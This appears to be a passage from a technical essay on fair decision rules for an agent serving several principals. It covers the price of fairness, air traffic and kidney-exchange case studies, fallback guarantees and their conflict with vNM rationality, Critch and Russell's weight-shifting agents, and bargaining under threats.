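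Bertsimas and colleagues call the efficiency lost by using a fair rule the price of fairness. When the maximums are equal, their rules are the same as Sobel's family, which runs from the plain sum through the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The agent maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over all principals, where u is a principal's utility and α measures aversion to inequality. This is the plain sum when α is 0. When α is 1, the agent instead maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which gives the Nash solution. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes max-min fairness, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible.

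For n principals, the share of the maximum sum that survives is at least the smallest value, for x between 1 and n, of

(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x).

For the Nash solution the exponent is 2, and the fraction simplifies to (x + n/x − 1)/n. This is smallest when x is √n, so the share of total value lost is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n. For max-min fairness the exponent is 1, and the fraction is n/(x(n + 1 − x)). This is smallest when x is halfway between 1 and n, so the share lost is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

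| Principals | Highest cost of the Nash solution | Highest cost of max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Losses this large occur only when principals differ greatly in what it takes to serve them. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a computer network in which four people share two links, each with a capacity of 1. One person needs only the first link, one needs only the second, and the other two need both at once. Each could get a rate of 1 if nobody else used the network. The plain sum gives the links to the two people with short connections, for a total of 2, and the others get nothing. The Nash solution gives 1/2 to each person with a short connection and 1/4 to each of the others, for a total of 1.5, which is exactly the 25% loss in the table. Max-min fairness gives everyone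 1/3 and loses 33%.

The bound for Ana and Ben is 8.6% if we measure their gains as shares of their ideal gains, so that both have the same maximum. The Nash solution's actual loss in those units is below 0.1%. Their frontier curves smoothly, and neither is much harder to serve than the other in those units. If the principals' maximums differ, the bounds rise with the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

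### Air traffic

When bad weather reduces the capacity of American airports, the Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which flights to delay. In the period that Bertsimas and colleagues studied, it used a rule called ration by schedule, which prioritizes flights in the order of the original timetable. Researchers had proposed plans that would cut total delay by close to 10%, but the agency had adopted none of them. Bertsimas and colleagues say a main reason was that the proposals didn't address whether the airlines would share the savings equitably.

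They simulated the alternatives using historical data from two days of bad weather, with four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. An airline's utility is the delay it saves compared with the existing rule, ration by schedule, which is therefore the fallback. A minute of delay in the air counts as 1.5 minutes on the ground. They measured delay first per flight and then per passenger. The table gives the total savings, with the efficiency loss in brackets.

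| Day and measure | Plain sum | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2005, flight minutes | 4,230 | 3,952.5 (6.6%) | 3,870 (8.5%) |
| 27 July 2006, flight minutes | 3,337.5 | 3,165 (5.2%) | 3,150 (5.6%) |
| 13 May 2005, thousand passenger-minutes | 575.7 | 445.0 (22.7%) | 397.8 (30.9%) |
| 27 July 2006, thousand passenger-minutes | 445.6 | 350.6 (21.3%) | 326.4 (26.8%) |

Their model doesn't allow negative savings, so every allocation in the table, including the plain sum's, leaves each airline at least as well off as its fallback. But the plain sum can leave an airline with no saving. On the first day, it saved one airline 2,250 flight minutes, two others 990 each and the fourth none. The smallest saving under the Nash solution was 892.5 minutes, and max-min fairness saved all four airlines 967.5 each.

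Measured in flight minutes, the losses are far below the limits of 25% and 36% for four principals. For the same flights and weather, they are much higher in passenger-minutes, because two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two. An hour saved for the airlines with more passengers per flight added more to the total, so maximizing the plain sum gave them the entire saving on both days.

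The percentage lost also depends on the baseline. On the first day, ration by schedule caused 46,821 minutes of delay, and the best plan would have cut that to 42,591. The Nash solution gave up 6.6% of those savings, so its total delay was only 0.7% higher than the best plan's.

### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors so that every patient gets a compatible kidney. A hospital can arrange swaps among its own pairs or submit them to a clearinghouse that matches pairs from many hospitals. A hospital's fallback is the number of transplants it can arrange internally. Buying or selling organs is illegal in the United States and much of the world, so the clearinghouse can't compensate a hospital in cash for a lost transplant.

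*Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2013) gives a small example of the conflict. Hospital A has two pairs that can swap with each other, and hospital B has two pairs that can't. The largest possible exchange matches both of B's pairs and one of A's, for three transplants. But A could do two transplants by itself, so the only matching that respects its fallback is its internal swap, which leaves B with nothing and reduces the total from three transplants to two.

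The worst case depends on how many pairs can join a single exchange. An exchange of k pairs needs 2k operating rooms and surgical teams at about the same time, so programmes limit its size. If only two pairs can swap, the guarantee loses no transplants, because the clearinghouse can start from each hospital's internal swaps and reach the maximum total by rearranging partners and adding swaps, without dropping any patient. If three or more can take part, the guarantee can reduce the number of transplants to 1/(k − 1) of the maximum. For k = 3, suppose hospital A has three pairs that can swap in a circle. The clearinghouse could instead use two of those pairs in separate three-way exchanges, each with two pairs from other hospitals, and arrange six transplants. A would get two of them, one fewer than by itself. Guaranteeing A three transplants reduces the total from six to three.

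In simulations, the average loss is much smaller. Ashlagi and Roth drew blood types and tissue sensitivities from American data, gave each hospital ten incompatible pairs on average, allowed exchanges of up to three pairs, and ran 500 trials for each number of hospitals. With 2 hospitals, the largest matchings averaged 7.07 transplants and the largest that respected every fallback averaged 6.91, a loss of 2.3%. With 16 hospitals, the averages were 88.81 and 88.08, a loss of 0.8%. The average loss was less than one transplant for every number of hospitals simulated.

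Ashlagi and Roth also prove that the loss stays around 1% in large pools, and their proof shows where it comes from. The most useful pairs have a patient with blood type AB, who can accept a kidney of any blood type, and a donor with type O, who can give to patients of any type. The matching with the most transplants uses each of these pairs in a three-way exchange that helps two hard-to-match patients. Some hospitals could instead have swapped such a pair internally with its opposite, a type O patient with a type AB donor. Guaranteeing those hospitals their fallbacks means making these two-way swaps, so each useful pair involved helps one hard-to-match patient instead of two. The loss is small because only about 1% of pairs are of this useful kind. Ashlagi and Roth see little reason to regret it, because a clearinghouse that maximised transplants would leave every type O patient with a type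 AB donor unmatched.

The proof assumes that no hospital is too large, and in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations the size limit is at least 70 pairs. The proof also concerns only the number of transplants per hospital, so it doesn't determine which of a hospital's patients get them. Ashlagi and Roth say that their positive results also hold under a stronger guarantee that every patient the hospital could have matched internally still gets a kidney.

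Without a guarantee, hospitals can keep back the pairs that they can match internally and submit only the difficult ones, as some already did. If all 16 hospitals in the simulation do this, the total falls from 88.81 transplants to 76.89, including the internal ones. This loss of 11.92 transplants is about 16 times the 0.73 lost by adding the guarantee. The plain sum looks best only if hospitals submit all their pairs despite the incentive to withhold some.

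Ashlagi and Roth doubt that a law could force hospitals to take part. A hospital could formally submit every pair but set a maximum travel distance of zero, so that only its internal matches would be acceptable.

The guarantee also doesn't by itself make full participation the best strategy. Suppose a hospital has one easy pair (a type A patient with a type O donor) and two hard pairs (type O patients with type A donors), either of which could swap with the easy one. It might hold back the easy pair, wait to see whether the clearinghouse matches the hard ones, and use the easy pair for a swap with one left unmatched. To prevent this, Ashlagi and Roth propose a "bonus mechanism". The clearinghouse first reserves places for the hard pairs that each hospital could have matched internally. It then fills the remaining places by a lottery in which each hospital has as many tickets as it has hard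 pairs, including those with a reserved place. In their example, the hospital expects 2.60 transplants if it submits all its pairs and 2.53 if it holds back the easy one. For large pools, they prove that complete reporting is close to every hospital's best strategy if the others report completely, and that the mechanism still loses only about 1% of transplants.

Unlike the model's pools, real ones contain many patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney, partly because hospitals submit their hardest cases and keep the others. Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that their results describe such patients less well than the rest.

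## Can an agent that respects fallbacks still choose consistently?

An agent that maximises a weighted sum without floors is vNM-rational, because the sum for a gamble is always the average of the sums for its possible results. This reasoning fails once floors are added, because mixing an unacceptable option with something very good for Ben can make the mixture acceptable. The agent's choice between two options may then depend on an unrelated third option.

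### How a floor reverses a choice

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and their fallbacks are still 2 and 8. The agent must choose between X, worth 7 to each of them, and Y, worth 5 to Ana and 8 to Ben. X has the higher sum, 14 against 13, but leaves Ben 1 below his fallback, so the agent chooses Y.

Now suppose a fair coin flip comes first. On tails, both principals get Z, worth (2, 9). On heads, the agent chooses between X and Y. Planning to choose X gives expected utilities of (4.5, 8), and planning to choose Y gives (3.5, 8.5). Both plans meet both floors, so the agent plans to choose X, which has the higher sum (12.5 against 12).

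The independence axiom rules out this reversal. Z has the same probability in both plans, so it shouldn't affect how the agent ranks X and Y. It does here because Z gives Ben 1 more than his fallback, and a floor on his expected utility lets that surplus make up for a shortfall on heads.

The agent violates continuity too. It ranks (6, 8) above (2, 8) because its sum is higher, and (2, 8) above (7, 7) because (7, 7) puts Ben below his floor of 8. Continuity requires some gamble between (6, 8) and (7, 7) to be exactly as good as (2, 8). But any chance of (7, 7) lowers Ben's expected utility below 8, so the agent ranks every such gamble below (2, 8).

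Replacing the hard floor with a steep penalty restores continuity but not independence. Suppose the agent subtracts 10 from the sum for each unit by which Ben's expected utility falls short of 8. X then scores 4 and Y scores 13, but the two plans still score 12.5 and 12, so the reversal remains. As in the outline of Harsanyi's proof, a vNM-rational group that respects unanimous preferences must score gambles with a linear function of a and b, and this score isn't linear because the penalty changes its slope at b = 8.

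The agent could instead apply the penalty to each final result and then take the average. This makes it vNM-rational, but it can then choose an option that both principals like less. For example, suppose the options are a sure (4.5, 8.1) and an even gamble between (3, 9.5) and (7, 7). Ana expects 5 from the gamble and Ben expects 8.25, so both prefer it. The agent scores the gamble's two results at 12.5 and 4, which average 8.25, and the sure option at 12.6, so it chooses the sure option. Mongin and Pivato distinguish respecting unanimous preferences *ex ante*, before people know how an uncertain matter turns out, from respecting them *ex post*, once they know. An agent that penalises final shortfalls respects unanimity only ex post. An agent that uses either kind of penalty therefore violates one of Harsanyi's premises.

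### Paying twice to end up worse off

If the coin lands on heads and the agent applies the floors again, as if the choice between X and Y were new, it will prefer Y, although it planned to choose X.

A dealer could exploit this. Suppose the agent plans to choose Y. The dealer offers to replace Y with X for a fee worth 0.1 to Ana, which she pays only on heads. The agent accepts because the new plan is worth (4.45, 8), which raises the sum from 12 to 12.45. The coin lands on heads, which leaves Ana and Ben with (6.9, 7) and breaches Ben's floor. The dealer offers to swap X back for Y for another 0.1. The agent accepts, and Ana and Ben end up with (4.8, 8) instead of the (5, 8) they would have had without the dealer.

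An agent that foresees its own change of mind turns down the first trade and keeps the plan with Y. It pays no fees, but it can never benefit from the plan with X, because it knows it won't carry that plan out. An agent that sticks to its plans accepts the first trade and refuses the second. It gets the higher sum on average, but on heads it leaves Ben with 7, although his own assistant would have given him 8.

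### Bargaining solutions and coin tosses

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions have the same difficulty. Peitler calls a bargaining solution rational if its choices in each problem are the most preferred ones under some vNM-rational preference, which may differ from problem to problem. He considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both solutions prescribe a fair coin toss. A vNM-rational arbitrator values the toss at the average of the two possible awards, so it can't be better than both. Such an arbitrator might toss the coin if indifferent between the awards, but would then be equally willing to give the item to either person outright.

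Principals with fallbacks may have good reason to insist on a coin toss. Suppose an item is worth 10 to each of two principals, and each could get 4 elsewhere. Giving the item to either one leaves the other 4 below their fallback, while a coin toss gives each an expected 5. Respecting both fallbacks therefore requires the toss, but no vNM-rational agent strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible outcomes.

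Peitler turns the argument into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". If a rule selects an option when the agent can't randomise, it must still select that option when the agent can. Suppose the agent can give either principal up to 10 if the other gets at most 4, and both fallbacks are 0. When the agent can't randomise, the Nash solution selects (10, 4) and (4, 10), while a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for such cases selects (4, 4). When it can, both rules select only (7, 7) in expectation, so both violate the axiom.

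As Peitler acknowledges, this axiom imposes no constraint when the agent can always randomise, as Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky, assumed. In that setting the Nash solution to any single problem also maximises some weighted sum, so a vNM-rational agent could have chosen it. The inconsistency appears only when we compare choices across problems, or when the agent reconsiders after seeing the outcome of the randomisation.

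Some economists have drawn the opposite lesson, that fairness requires giving up vNM-rationality for groups. Peitler thinks the coin's appeal comes from things the example is supposed to leave out. People may mind losing less after a public toss than after a direct award, but then the toss produces better results, and a vNM-rational arbitrator can prefer it. Imagining a secret toss removes this effect. A coin also restrains a biased arbitrator, but Peitler assumes the arbitrator is neutral. Principals who share a real agent often can't be sure of that, so the coin still has this advantage for them.

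Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. That figure is weak support, because most of those parties probably didn't have equally good claims, and an arbitrator who finds that one side is right has no reason to toss a coin.

Garrabrant, who linked the Nash solution to utilitarianism, accepts the conflict and rejects the independence axiom. In his example, a married couple is choosing between Atlanta, which the wife prefers, and Boston, which the husband prefers. His preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then he hears of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which his wife finds about as good as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of getting the job. They decide to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because he already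 does so well in the likelier case.

An example with invented numbers shows that the Nash product behaves this way. Suppose that, measured from fallbacks of 0, Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 to the wife and 0.3, 0.6 and 1 to the husband. Without California, the product is higher for Boston (0.24) than for Atlanta (0.18). With an 80% chance of California, a plan to choose Atlanta otherwise gives expected utilities of 0.44 and 0.86, with a product of 0.378. A plan to choose Boston otherwise gives 0.40 and 0.92, with a lower product of 0.368.

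If the job falls through and someone offers them Boston for a penny, the couple in Garrabrant's example refuses and moves to Atlanta as planned. They would do so even if they had never discussed the possibility, as long as they would have agreed to it in advance. The husband would then have neither the job nor the city he prefers, and he would be asked to honour an agreement he never made. The couple might instead agree to move to Boston and have him pay his wife compensation, but Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is available.

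### Planning ahead and deciding later

If a rule breaks independence, the result can depend on when the agent applies it. Suppose the agent will have ten hours to divide between Ana and Ben, whose fallbacks are both 0. An hour is always worth 1 to Ana, but a fair coin will determine whether it is worth 1 or 3 to Ben.

An agent that waits for the coin and then applies the Nash solution gives Ana and Ben five hours each, whichever way it lands. The outcomes are (5, 5) and (5, 15), so on average Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 10. An agent that applies the Nash solution to the whole plan gives Ana all the hours when they are worth 1 to Ben and gives Ben all the hours when they are worth 3, so Ana still expects 5 but Ben expects 15. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also yields expected payoffs of (5, 10) if the agent waits, but (6, 12) if it plans ahead.

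With fixed weights, the agent makes the same choice whether it decides before or after the coin lands. For example, if Ana's weight is twice Ben's, the agent gives Ana the hours that are worth 1 to Ben and gives Ben the hours that are worth 3 to him. Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that weighted sums are the only Pareto-optimal rules with this property, which he states as a linearity condition.

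A weaker requirement is that planning ahead should never leave anyone worse off on average than waiting. Myerson calls this concavity and proves that a Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies both concavity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be utilitarian or egalitarian. The equal-gains rule satisfies concavity. In the example, it gives each principal 6.25 on average if the agent waits and 7.5 if the agent plans ahead.

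The Nash solution fails the test. Suppose that on tails the agent has no hours to divide and Ben receives 9. If the agent waits for the coin flip, it splits the hours evenly on heads, so Ana expects 2.5 and Ben expects 7. If it plans ahead, it gives Ana nearly all the hours on heads to make up for the 9 Ben gets on tails, and each expects 4.75. Ben would therefore rather the agent wait, and Ana would rather it plan ahead, so they could disagree about when to apply a rule they both accept.

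*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (2018) reports that relative utilitarianism, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, remains efficient when the principals view their problem as a lottery over future problems. This advantage depends on setting the scales once for the whole lottery. In the example with two values for an hour, scaling once leads to (5, 15). Rescaling after the coin lands makes all divisions tie in both cases, so the agent could still end up at (5, 10).

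### A procedure with a plan

One reply is that a rule for a group is a procedure and need not be a preference. The vNM axioms describe how one person ranks gambles, so they don't have to hold for a contract or a voting rule. If Ana and Ben each have consistent preferences and have both agreed to the floors, they needn't mind that their joint choices don't look like one person's. This answers the charge of irrationality, but Ana still lost her fees because the agent applied the procedure twice to the same decision.

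The agent can avoid the inconsistency by choosing a complete policy at the start, subject to floors on expected utilities, and then following it. When the feasible set is convex, it can add the floors' shadow prices to the original weights once and maximise the adjusted sum from then on, so its weights stay stable. With the coin and Z, the floors don't force any change, so the weights remain equal and the agent chooses X on heads. Without the coin, preferring Y to X requires Ben's weight to be at least twice Ana's. Each problem has consistent weights on its own, and the reversal comes from comparing the two.

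An agent must therefore not recompute its weights halfway through a problem. Tercan and Ozay observe more generally that the best constrained policy may depend on the starting state. An agent that treats its current state as a new start may then switch to a different policy.

Ties make the commitment harder to keep. In the example with Cara, the project and working for her score the same at the adjusted weights, so a coin toss decides between them. If the project wins, Cara is at −1 and has reason to ask the agent to reopen the decision. The agent has no reason to reopen it on its own, but no reason to refuse her either. If the floors applied again after the toss, the agent could never take on the project, and the highest possible sum would fall from 2 to 1.

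### When the principals disagree about the facts

So far, Ana and Ben have agreed on every probability. If they disagree, a policy can look good to both of them at the start because each expects to be right. In 2017, Critch worked out what an efficient agent must do in this case, and Critch and Russell refined the result. The agent has to judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs and shift weight towards whoever predicts its observations better.

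The proof turns two sets of beliefs into one:

1. Choose starting weights for Ana and Ben that add up to 1.
2. Imagine that a hidden coin with these odds is tossed before anything else happens. If it picks Ana, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts. If it picks Ben, the same goes for him.
3. In this imaginary world, a policy's expected utility is Ana's starting weight times the utility she expects by her own beliefs, plus the same product for Ben. As with any convex feasible set, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises this sum for some starting weights.
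4. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds in Ana's favour by the probability she gave it, divided by the probability Ben gave it. These updated odds are the weights the agent uses for its next decision.

The coin is a device for the proof, and an odd one because, as Critch points out, using it means treating a principal who is right about the world as though their goals were right too.

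In Critch and Russell's cake example, a whole cake is worth 30 and half is worth 20. Ana is 90% sure the cake is red, Ben is 90% sure it is green, and they start with equal weights. If the cake turns out to be red, the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1, so Ana's share of the weight rises to 90%, above the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If it is green, Ben gets the whole cake in the same way. The shifting weights therefore produce the policy that fixed weights could not, and each expects 27 from it.

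This is a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake. Neither principal cares about the colour itself. Critch and Russell compare it with two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a fact that then matters to whoever holds the money. The agent bets only if the principals disagree strongly. If each were only 60% sure of being right, each would expect 18 from betting, and the agent would split the cake instead.

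This agent is consistent even though its weights change. It maximises expected utility in the single imaginary world with the hidden coin, so it is vNM-rational there and never prefers to depart from its plan. A floor that applies only at the start is compatible with this, because it only limits the starting weights. For example, if both fallbacks are 15, any starting weight for Ana between 5.3% and 94.7% gives each principal more than 15 by their own beliefs.

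The result makes the demanding assumption that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben had looked into the baker's window, Ana should learn from his confidence instead of betting against it. Critch lists this among his open problems and suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. He also worries that principals would misstate their beliefs or exaggerate their fallbacks to get a better deal.

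### A guarantee before or after the cake arrives

With fallbacks of 15, the bet gives both principals an expected payoff well above their fallbacks when they agree to it. But once the agent sees the colour, one of them is certain to get nothing. Requiring the agent to meet the fallbacks after the colour is known would prevent this. If the cake is red, the agent has to give Ben an expected 15. To do so with the least loss to Ana, it splits the cake with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives it all to her, which yields expected payoffs of 22.5 for Ana and 15 for Ben. If the cake is green, Ana gets 15 and Ben gets 22.5.

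Before the colour is known, each principal then expects 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.75 by their own estimate, which is 5.25 less than without the later guarantee. Ben still has a one-in-four chance of getting nothing when the cake is red, because the floor applies to his expected utility and not to the slice he receives. If the floor applies to the slice too, the agent can only split the cake.

| When the floor of 15 applies | Result if the cake is red | What each expects at the start |
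|---|---|---|
| At the start only | (30, 0) | 27 |
| After the colour is known | (22.5, 15) | 21.75 |
| To the final slice | (20, 20) | 20 |

For each unit the agent guarantees to the loser, the winner gives up half a unit. Ana thinks she has a 90% chance of giving up that half unit and a 10% chance of receiving the whole one, so she expects to lose 0.35 units for each unit added to the floor. The same holds for Ben.

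These losses exist only according to the principals' own beliefs, which can't both be right. If the true probability of red is p, the bet is worth 30p to Ana and 30(1 − p) to Ben. That always adds up to 30, whereas an even split is worth 40 in total. Unless p is one half, the bet is worth less than 15 to one of them from the start. So a floor applied at the start protects Ben only to the extent that his forecasts are accurate. The later floor protects him even if he is badly wrong about the colour, in which case the 5.25 he expects to lose from it mostly reflects his overconfidence.

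### Watching a principal lose

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind to see how the losing side would view it. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), they placed it on a grid representing a frozen lake with two goals. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and sliding the agent to a neighbouring square. The agent can always see where it is. Desai and colleagues computed its policy with a standard planning method, using 331 sample points for the possible divisions of weight between the two principals.

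In the first run, the ice wasn't slippery. The agent first headed for goal 2, but every successful move reduced the second principal's share of the weight. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. The second principal gave eight such moves a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the first was certain of them. If the starting weights had been equal, the first principal's share would have risen from 50% to about 86%.

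In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to 0 and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of 0 stays at 0 because the agent updates weights only by multiplying them. If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have cut the odds in their favour to a twentieth, and about 14 successful moves would have restored them.

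Desai and colleagues then estimated the reward the losing principal expected at each point, because a party that expects little from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations from every position along the two routes, using the losing principal's own beliefs about the ice. In the first run, the second principal thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when their expected reward dropped sharply. In the second run, the first principal's expected reward collapsed after a single move.

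The test was very small, and its principals had no fallbacks and couldn't leave, so it shows when a principal would want to quit but not what would happen next. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected that the work isn't reinforcement learning, because the agent plans with known models and doesn't learn from rewards. Another doubted that human principals would agree to the bet or feel good about it, because people often favour a fair arrangement over an efficient but unfair one. On honesty, one reviewer thought the agent would give principals a reason to report accurate beliefs, since accuracy earns them more weight. That holds for a principal who knows how the world works, but it doesn't remove Critch's worry about exaggerated fallbacks.

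### When a principal can walk away

Critch and Russell say that contracts that settle bets could make negotiations more successful if the principals stay willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A floor at the start is enough only if that condition holds. Suppose the cake is red and Ben is free to leave with his 15. If he leaves, the shared agent is gone and Ana also gets 15. She would rather the agent offer Ben 15 and give her 22.5. Principals who can't bind themselves will end up with the later floor whether or not they wrote it into the agent, and each can expect only 21.75.

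A binding contract would be worth up to 5.25 to each of them at the start. A contract could also allow exit but impose a penalty worth 10 on anyone who leaves. Ben's option on red would then be worth 5 instead of 15, so the agent would have to offer him only 5. Each principal would expect 25.25 at the start, and the loser would still get something.

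## Should a principal's fallback be protected at all?

Critch starts from the fact that a principal who can walk away will get at least its fallback, whether or not anyone thinks it deserves to. If two parties can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system that both find attractive, each will obtain its own system instead. He argues that it then no longer matters whose values the shared system ought to have served. A couple might end up with two household robots working against each other, and two states might enter an arms race that leaves each less time to make sure its systems are safe.

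Critch adds that a complicated negotiation drives parties towards separate systems. A guarantee on fallbacks is fairly easy to negotiate, because Ben can check it by comparing two of his own utilities. To judge a set of weights, he would also need to know Ana's utilities and what the agent would do under those weights.

### A principal who can't refuse

Critch's argument gives Ana a reason to offer Ben 8 only while Ben can refuse. Suppose they work for the same company, which replaces Ben's assistant with a shared one without asking him. The agent can then choose (7.07, 7.07) without risking its own existence. Anyone who objects on Ben's behalf needs a moral claim, for example that nobody may make one person worse off to benefit others. The usual ground for this claim is that the gain and the loss go to different people, so Ana's extra 1.07 does nothing for Ben.

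Prudence and morality can also set the floor at different levels. Treutlein gives a three-party example, which we adapt here with new numbers and the names Ana, Ben and Cara. If each pursues their own goals, Ana and Ben get 5 each and Cara gets 15, because she happens to benefit from what the other two do. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But Ana and Ben have a goal in common, and if they pursue it together, they get 8 each and Cara gets 5. Ana and Ben can therefore do better without Cara than under any agreement that gives her 15 or more.

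So on prudential grounds Cara is guaranteed only 5, although she would have had 15 if nobody had bargained. It isn't obvious that she is owed more on moral grounds, because Ana and Ben would only be giving up something that benefited her by accident.

### Losing one trade to gain on many

In *Gains from trade*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2013) argues that a party should sometimes accept a deal that leaves it worse off. His rule scales each party's utility so that 0 is the default, where they don't trade, and 1 is what the party would get if it completely controlled the other's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of these scaled utilities.

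Armstrong wants the rule to reflect differences in power. He imagines a government that spans a galaxy trading with a slug that owns at most one leaf. If we scaled each utility from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output would go to the slug. Under his rule, the most the government can gain is one leaf, so that leaf counts as 1. The slug has to gain a galaxy's worth of leaves to score the same, so the government's preferences dominate the sum.

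Suppose the best deal available is worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other. The sum is 1/4, which is more than the 0 they get without a deal, so Armstrong's rule selects it. He accepts the loss because the roles may be reversed next time, and a party equally likely to be on either side expects 1/8 per trade. He also considers a variant that allows only improvements on the default. Here it rules out both this deal and its reverse, so everybody gets 0. He also limits the risk. Because the sum can't fall below 0 and nobody can get more than 1, no party can lose more than the most it could have gained.

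The argument depends on equal odds of being on either side, and a commenter on the post used an example to show how much this matters. Alice, Carol and Dave all value resources at a constant rate. Alice has 1 and expects to meet either Carol, who has 1.01, or Dave, who has 0.01, with equal probability. The frontier is straight, so whoever brings more resources takes everything. Alice gets nothing if she meets Carol and 1.01 if she meets Dave, so on average she gets 0.505, about half of what she started with.

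Armstrong replied that he had assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet. He agreed that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here, then the variant restricted to improvements, and his own rule last. He also pointed out that the objection weakens if Dave is only slightly poorer than Alice. If Dave has 0.99, Alice averages 0.995 and nearly breaks even, but she doesn't gain, because trading along a straight frontier only moves resources around.

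Another commenter noticed that the rule can give Alice a reason to refuse free resources. Suppose she has 1.01 and Carol has 1, so Alice is about to take everything. Someone offers Alice another 1 and Carol another 1.02. Both would be richer, but Carol would have slightly more than Alice and take everything, so Alice turns the offer down.

Treutlein objects that the benefits of trading many times don't require a rule that sums scaled utilities. The parties can include uncertainty about future partners in the feasible set, then apply the Nash solution to what each expects from the whole series. In Armstrong's example, accepting both the deal and its mirror image gives each party an expected utility of 1/8, which is above both fallbacks. A floor on expected utility over the whole series allows the losses that Armstrong wants to allow. It also forbids Alice's gamble on Carol and Dave, because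 0.505 is less than 1. Much of the disagreement is thus about whether the guarantee covers each trade or all of them together. A guarantee over all of them works only if a party stays in the arrangement after drawing the losing side.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being any of the principals, knows even less than Armstrong's traders. The project worth 2 each to Ana and Ben and −1 to Cara gives the observer an expected utility of 1, while the best outcome that respects Cara's fallback, (1, 1, 0), gives 2/3. With ten principals, of whom only one loses, the expected utilities are 1.7 and 0.9. If Cara can veto a project that is worth 100 each to Ana and Ben and −1 to her, they are about 66 and 0. It's hard to call the observer reckless for accepting a one-in-three chance of losing 1 in exchange for a two-in-three chance of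 gaining 100.

The observer doesn't treat fallbacks as special. Ben's 8 is only what he would get in one possible arrangement, and the observer slightly prefers (7.07, 7.07) to (6, 8) because its average is 0.07 higher.

Cara can answer that she was never the observer. She knows which principal she is, and she never had a chance of being Ana or Ben. The observer's choice may show what a fair-minded outsider would recommend, but it doesn't show that Cara agreed to it. Her answer is weaker when the principals really don't know which position they will be in. If three departments sign up for a shared assistant before anyone knows which of them will lose from its projects, each has an expected utility of 1 from projects like this and a fallback of 0, so all three would sign. Here the observer's reasoning and a floor on expected utility lead to the same policy.

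### Unjust fallbacks

A guarantee protects a principal's fallback regardless of how the principal acquired it. Suppose Ben's assistant is worth 8 to him only because he copied it from Ana's work without permission, and that his fallback would otherwise be 2, like hers. If both fallbacks are 2, the Nash solution gives each of them 7.07. If Ben's is 8, it gives Ana 4.25 and Ben 9.05. The copying therefore leaves Ana 2.82 worse off even after they cooperate, and guaranteeing Ben at least 8 makes his advantage permanent.

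Ignoring Ben's fallback won't help Ana if he can still leave with the copy, because she would then be back at 2. She does better to meet his terms unless someone, such as a court, can take the copy away. In that case, it is better to correct the fallback before protecting it. Prudence supports a floor at what Ben can actually get, while the moral claim supports a floor no higher than what he is entitled to.

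The guarantee also does very little for a principal with nothing to fall back on, because the agent promises them only that they will get no less than 0.

### Threats

A principal can also improve its position by making the other's fallback worse. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, explains how this works when two parties can pay each other and split the gains from agreement equally. Suppose Ana acquires an option that she doesn't care about and that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid. If she says she will use it unless they reach a deal, Ben's fallback falls by $1,000 and the gain from a deal rises by the same amount. Ana's half of the gain rises by $500, though she never uses the option. Ben still ends up above his lowered fallback, as the guarantee requires.

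Treutlein gives an example in which a threat leaves its target worse off than if there had been no deal. Two players would each get 3 without an agreement and could get 4 each by cooperating, which is also the Nash solution measured from (3, 3). But the second player can take an action that reduces its own utility to 2 and the first player's to −3. If (−3, 2) counts as the fallback, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player gets more than its fallback of −3, but 0.5 less than if the two had never bargained.

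One response is to count only fallbacks that the parties would carry out. Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each side's action is best for itself, given what the other side would do. In Treutlein's example, this fallback is (3, 3), so the threat has no effect. Diffractor acknowledges two problems with the proposal. Many pairs of actions can meet this condition, with no principled way to choose among them. And with three or more players, it's unclear what a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether the others fight or cooperate.

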